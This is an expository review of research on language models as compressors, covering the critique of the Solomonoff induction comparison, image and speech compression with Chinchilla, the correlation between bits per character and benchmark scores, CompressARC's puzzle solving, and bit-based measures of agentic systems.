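At the scale of a real language model, the guarantee for an individual source can be too weak to rule anything out. If a model loses 0.01 bits per token more than the ideal, the gap over 100,000 tokens is 1,000 bits. For a source with a weight of one in a thousand, the bound on the total squared error is about 1.1 million, but the total over 100,000 predictions cannot exceed 200,000 anyway. The bound on the average over sources is still informative, at about 0.007 per token.

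### Where the assumptions come from

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, by Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), disputes the comparison on the basis of the training objective. Log loss rewards a model for matching the distribution of its training data, and the formula doesn't list programs or weight them by length. If engineers double the share of computer code in the data, the best possible model will assign code twice the probability. More computation brings a model closer to that distribution but doesn't change it. Even in the experiment by Grau-Moya and colleagues, the preference for short programs came from the process that generated the data.

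This is correct, and it fits the mixture argument, in which the weights also come from the data. Zenil and colleagues accept that a network could learn something like a limited version of Solomonoff induction, but they claim that low log loss doesn't establish that it has. Ordinary text gives little reason to expect weights of the form 2^−K, because it is full of English, which has a very complex source, and contains hardly any output from most short programs.

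Wan and Mei argue for the stronger view that reducing log loss in itself approximates Solomonoff's prior. According to Zenil and colleagues, Wan and Mei combine a trained language model with arithmetic coding to build a family of programs that each print a given text x. The combined weight of these programs is a lower bound on M(x), and the bound rises as the model's loss on x falls. But all the other programs that print x also contribute to M(x), so the bound can rise without coming close to M(x). Wan and Mei's later version assumes that the bound is already close to M(x), which is most of what a sceptic would want them to prove.

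Sterkenburg objects that it means almost nothing to call a system an approximation of Solomonoff induction. For any computable prediction method, one can design a universal machine and choose limits on its running time so that the method counts as an approximation. The claim has content only if its defenders first fix the machine and justify their choice.

Li and Teng's results show how much that choice can matter. If programs for any source differ in length by at most c bits between two machines, a predictor trained on one machine's mixture has an average excess error on the other's of at most a constant times c + 4^c η. Even for c = 10, the gap η is multiplied by about a million. Shen and colleagues consider a difference of a few hundred bits realistic between natural programming languages, and the bound is useless for a c that large.

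Sterkenburg also doubts that Solomonoff's theory justifies a preference for simplicity. The proof that M learns every computable source works with any positive weights on the sources. Simplicity does affect how quickly M learns a source, because simpler sources get more weight and so have smaller error bounds. But this helps only if the sources we meet are simple on the chosen machine, which the theorem doesn't show.

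Sterkenburg applies this to a 2025 study by Mingard and colleagues, who set the weights of small neural networks at random and recorded which true-or-false functions the networks computed. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. A function's frequency roughly followed 2^−K̃, where K̃ is a complexity measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which looks for repeated strings. Mingard and colleagues saw a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg considers the finding interesting but thinks the link to a universal prior adds nothing to it. The networks have one particular bias, and an explanation of their success would have to show which kinds of data that bias suits.

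### A direct test

Zenil and colleagues also tested 26 versions of language models from five families, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on predicting the next digit in sequences from a fixed collection of 177,591 programs. They compared the models with the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, which predicts each symbol from how often it has occurred so far. A mixture that gives this code a weight of 0.10 encodes any sequence in at most −log2(0.10) = 3.32 bits more than the code itself, for the same reason that M stays close to every computable source.

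None of the models stayed within 3.32 bits of the simple code. After 24 symbols, the best model was 4.5 bits behind it, the median 36.5 and the worst 128. Over 256 symbols, the three closest models settled at 7 to 13 bits behind, while others kept falling further behind. The models also gave some probability to continuations that no program in the collection produces.

For most of these models, the result is good evidence against the claim that they predict such sequences as a universal mixture would. It is less clear for the best three, which settled 7 to 13 bits behind the simple code, because a mixture that gave that code a weight between about 1/128 and 1/8,000 would do the same. The test included no model above 35 billion parameters, so it provides little evidence about the largest systems, although Zenil and colleagues found no sign that size brought the models they tested closer to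 Solomonoff's weighting. Passing the test would not have shown that a model approximates Solomonoff induction either, because a predictor can keep up with a symbol-counting code without weighing any programs.

In another of their experiments, context tree weighting, a classical statistical compressor, predicted the next bit much better than a transformer did. But it was no better at extrapolating beyond the data or identifying the exact process that had generated them, so in this case better compression did not come from finding the underlying program.

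### The forecast about self-improvement

The paper's subtitle includes a forecast that self-improvement and the Singularity "Are Not Near Without Symbolic Model Synthesis". The mathematics behind this forecast concerns a model that trains its successor only on its own output. If the first model has distribution Q, the successor with the lowest log loss also has distribution Q, so perfect training yields a copy. With finite samples, the copies get worse. If each generation just copies the frequencies in N samples from the last, a standard measure of diversity falls by an average fraction of 1/N per generation.

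A little outside data can prevent this drift. In a version without sampling noise, if each generation mixes in a share of real data, starting at 1/2 and continuing with 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the model converges to the real distribution even though the share shrinks towards zero. If the shares are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the original error never goes away.

These results are sound, but they don't imply a timeline, and they apply only when a model has no independent check on its output. Zenil and colleagues agree that a proof checker, a program's measured running time or the rules of chess can provide such a check, even if the model generates all of its own training examples. They define symbolic model synthesis broadly, as building and testing explicit structures such as programs or equations, so a neural network that does this qualifies. They write that developers have already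 added such methods to their leading systems, including Fable and Astra. Zenil and colleagues no longer regard these systems as purely statistical language models, though they still consider them limited. By their own account, then, the argument about closed loops does not cover the systems most likely to contribute to AI research, so it gives little reason to think self-improvement is far off.

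## Do models that compress better also perform better?

Experiments provide good evidence that language models compress data well, and that models which compress better get higher test scores. It is much harder to show that better compression makes a model capable.

### Compressing pictures and speech with a text model

In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) combined language models with arithmetic coding to compress a gigabyte each of text, images and speech. The largest model, Chinchilla 70B, has 70 billion weights and was trained mainly on websites, books and code.

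A text model can't read pixels, so the researchers turned the pixels into characters. They cut greyscale patches of 32 by 64 pixels from ImageNet photographs and laid the rows of each patch end to end, giving 2,048 bytes. Each byte was a brightness from 0 to 255, but ASCII characters cover only 0 to 127, so they dropped the last bit of every byte, treated the remaining seven bits as a character, and attached the dropped bits to the compressed file. They did the same with recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, after reducing each sound sample to one byte. The dropped bits alone take up 12.5% of the original size.

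According to the abstract, Chinchilla compressed the images to 43.4% of their raw size and the speech to 16.4%. PNG, a format designed for images, reached 58.5%, and FLAC, designed for audio, reached 30.3%. The paper's results table gives weaker figures for Chinchilla, 48.0% and 21.0%, but these are still better than the figures for PNG and FLAC.

Chinchilla's training data probably included few if any images or recordings written out as text, so it must have picked up their patterns from the earlier part of each 2,048-byte chunk. Small transformers trained only on Wikipedia couldn't do this, and their compressed images were about twice the original size.

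None of these percentages includes Chinchilla's 140 gigabytes of weights. With them, the total for one gigabyte of data is about 14,000% of the original size. At the rate in the table, Chinchilla and its output together would take less space than PNG files only after about 1,300 gigabytes of images. Prequential coding avoids sending the weights, but Delétang and colleagues thought it would take a great deal of computation for models this large. The raw percentages are still the right measure of how well the model predicts.

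### Compression scores and test scores

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared 31 models on 12 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) covering general knowledge, coding and mathematics. They measured compression in bits per character, the total log loss on a text divided by its number of characters. Bits per token would have been unfair because models divide text into tokens differently. The texts were web pages, Python code and mathematics papers, with about 100 million characters or more of each. They used the newest texts available, from June to October 2023, to reduce the chance that a model had trained on them.

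Scores rose almost in a straight line as bits per character fell. The correlation was −0.93 overall, where −1 would be a perfect line, and about −0.94 to −0.95 within each subject. A typical model's average score was about 3 points off the line. The correlation was much weaker when the text didn't resemble the task, as when the researchers compared mathematics scores with the compression of ordinary web pages, or knowledge scores with the compression of code.

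A model that has seen the test questions in training can score well without being more capable. To detect this, Huang and colleagues looked at the 20% of tokens in each question to which a model gave the lowest probability. If even these probabilities were high, the model had probably seen the question before. Three of Alibaba's Qwen models gave these tokens unusually high probabilities on two mathematics benchmarks, so the researchers left those models out of the mathematics correlation. The DeepSeek-Coder models also scored consistently above the line. The researchers suspected that private training data had helped, but they had no reliable way to find out.

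The pattern also holds in newer models. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, tested 80 models of up to about 36 billion weights on text published shortly before the test in July 2026. They compared how well the models compressed scientific papers and code with their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The rank correlation between compressed size and score was −0.884, so models that compressed the text better tended to score higher.

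In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeated the earlier comparison with newer coding models and at first found no clear correlation, partly because of problems with the tests. StarCoder2-3B, for example, gave 136 empty answers on one benchmark. The researchers then briefly trained every model on the expected answer format, which cut that number to 1, and used a wider range of tasks and programming languages. After these changes, they found a strong logarithmic relationship. The correlation between bits per character and the logarithm of the score was −0.956, and a straight line fitted to the scores themselves had about twice the error. They suggest that the earlier straight line fitted only one end of this curve.

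*Compression Hacking* (2025) reports a weaker link between compression and capability, but it uses a different compression score, which may not behave like bits per character. Across model designs, the score had a correlation of 0.935 with model size but only 0.445 with capability.

### Equal compression, unequal scores

As with Image GPT, model size could account for both the better compression and the higher scores. Tan and colleagues found that a simple formula based only on the number of weights accounts for 91.5% of the variation in compression among their 80 models. If P is the number of weights in billions, the compressed size as a percentage of the original is about

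3.200 × P^−0.290 + 5.328.

This gives 7.1% for a model with 8 billion weights and 6.5% for one with 32 billion. Training data can also raise both scores. A model trained on more good code will probably predict and write code better, even if neither ability causes the other.

Log loss also gives a saved bit the same weight wherever it occurs in a text, while success at a task can depend on a few tokens. Suppose the solution to a mathematics problem has 500 tokens, and 5 of them are decisive. A model that gives each decisive token a probability of 0.9 gets all five right 59% of the time, compared with 3% for a model that gives each a probability of 0.5. The weaker model's log loss on those five tokens is only 4.2 bits higher, so it can match the stronger model's log loss on the whole solution by saving less than 0.01 bits on each of the other 495 tokens.

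Real models that compress almost equally well can also have very different scores, as these results from Huang and colleagues show.

| Subject | Model | Bits per character | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | CodeLlama-7B | 0.268 | 32.7 |
| Coding | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.262 | 46.6 |
| Coding | StarCoderBase | 0.255 | 33.8 |
| Mathematics | Llemma-7B | 0.431 | 34.7 |
| Mathematics | DeepSeek-LLM-67B | 0.430 | 44.2 |

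StarCoderBase compresses Python slightly better than DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B but scores almost 13 points lower. If DeepSeek-Coder did train on material similar to the tests, some of this gap does not reflect general ability. In mathematics, the specialist model Llemma-7B compresses papers as well as a general model almost ten times its size but scores 9.5 points lower. Compression is therefore a good guide to average ability across a varied group of models, but a poor way to choose between two models that compress about equally well.

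### Solving puzzles by compression alone

One way to separate compression from scale and data is to build a system that relies on almost nothing but compression. Liao and Gu (2025) did this in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* with CompressARC, a system that solves puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to shrink the big object and give it the colour of the scattered dots.

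CompressARC looks for a short program that prints the whole puzzle, including the missing grid. The program may print anything in the missing grid, so it needs no bits to correct that part. Liao and Gu expect the shortest program to use the hidden rule, because the rule saves bits on the known grids. The same rule should then fill in the missing grid correctly.

The program starts from random noise, which a neural network with only 76,000 weights turns into probabilities for the colour of every cell. Gradient descent reduces the sum of two terms. The first is the KL divergence between the noise's shifted distribution and its standard one. The second is the log loss on the known grids, which is the number of bits needed to correct the network's output. Training takes 2,000 steps, or about 20 minutes, per puzzle. The network starts from random weights on each puzzle and trains on that puzzle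 alone.

With two guesses per puzzle, CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the easier training set. A conventional image network, also trained on one puzzle at a time, solved 0.75% of the evaluation puzzles. The CompressARC paper placed third among those submitted to the ARC Prize, a competition based on these puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Systems that learn from large amounts of data do much better, and one built on a language model had already scored 87.5% in 2024.

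CompressARC shows that a search for short descriptions can find hidden rules without pretraining, but it doesn't isolate the effect of compression. Liao and Gu designed the network so that, by default, it treats all colours alike and ignores rotations and reflections. They also gave it special operations, such as shifting a grid by one pixel, and used the training puzzles to improve the design. They therefore supplied some of the knowledge that other systems learn from data. The conventional network differed in both its design and its objective, so we can't attribute the whole gap between 0.75% and 20% to compression.

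The quantity that CompressARC minimises also leaves out the network's weights. Liao and Gu treat the other parts as most of the program's length. But at 16 bits each, the weights would take about 1.2 million bits, while a full-sized grid of 30 by 30 cells in ten colours takes only about 3,000 bits to write out. CompressARC therefore minimises only part of the description, and the full program could be much longer than the puzzle.

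### Abilities that develop after pretraining

The studies by Huang and Tan cover only base models, which are trained only to predict text. Developers then teach these models to follow instructions and use reinforcement learning, which rewards them for succeeding at tasks. Huang and colleagues point out that a fine-tuned model is no longer meant to predict arbitrary text, so bits per character are not a fair measure of it. In 2024 they cited a common belief that later training changes a model's intelligence little. That belief is much harder to defend now that models learn to reason at length and use tools after pretraining.

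METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour. METR reported in November 2026 that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A system has to plan, test its work and recover from mistakes to complete a task of that length, and its average loss on other people's writing doesn't directly measure these abilities.

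Compression tests also use short texts. Huang and colleagues gave models at most 1,900 tokens of context, and the main test by Tan and colleagues stopped at 3,584. Text length can affect which model compresses better. On scientific papers, RWKV7-G1J-7.2B, which carries earlier text forward in a fixed-size memory, compressed slightly better than Qwen3-8B between the first and second kilobyte. Between the 16th and 32nd kilobyte, RWKV's compression rate was 0.37 percentage points worse than Qwen's.

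### Counting bits for a whole system

In *Agentic System as Compressor*, Qin and Zhang (2026) try to extend the measure to a model together with its tools. The sender and receiver have the same model, tools and documents, so the sender transmits only the extra information the receiver's system needs to produce the target. They measure a tool's value by the average number of bits it saves.

In one experiment, a small language model encoded 100 chess games. Each move took 9.8 bits when the model treated the game as ordinary text, and 6.5 bits when a chess program supplied the list of legal moves. In another experiment, a model had to produce the answers to 100 questions. Giving the model relevant documents cut the average encoding of an answer from 24.5 bits to 6.2, while irrelevant documents cut it to 21.5.

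When more than one answer is acceptable, the sender can run the system with different random seeds and send the number of one that works. Choosing among 32 seeds takes only 5 bits. If none works, the sender encodes a reference answer exactly, which usually takes far more bits. Qin and Zhang used this method to generate proteins that had to pass a check for membership of a given family. With feedback from a checker, the success rate rose from 68% to 98%, and the average message shrank from 403 bits to 28. Nearly all of the bits came from failures, which took over 1,000 bits each, so the shorter average message mostly reflects the higher success rate.

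When every system fails a task, measuring performance in bits is more informative than an ordinary test score. A tool that raises a system's chance of success from 2^−100 to 2^−10 saves 90 bits, but an ordinary test would give the system a score of zero with or without the tool. Measuring bits could therefore show progress on very hard tasks before any system can complete them.

The evidence so far is limited. The encoding models had fewer than a billion weights, and Qin and Zhang describe their experiments as exploratory. The method based on random seeds also requires the receiver to reproduce every step exactly, including any responses from outside services, which is difficult for a system that uses the live internet.

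Computing time is a more basic problem. If a program can check whether an answer is acceptable, a receiver with unlimited time needs almost no message, because it can try every possible answer until one passes. For example, given a provable statement and a proof checker, a short program will eventually find a proof by trying every candidate, so the proof has almost no complexity once the statement is known, however hard it is to find. Qin and Zhang therefore require a limit on computation and report how the result changes with it. In their test on 64 short stories, the receiver had to recreate each plot from a brief summary. The average message took 292 bits when the sender tried one summary per story, and 128 bits when it tried 64 and kept the best.
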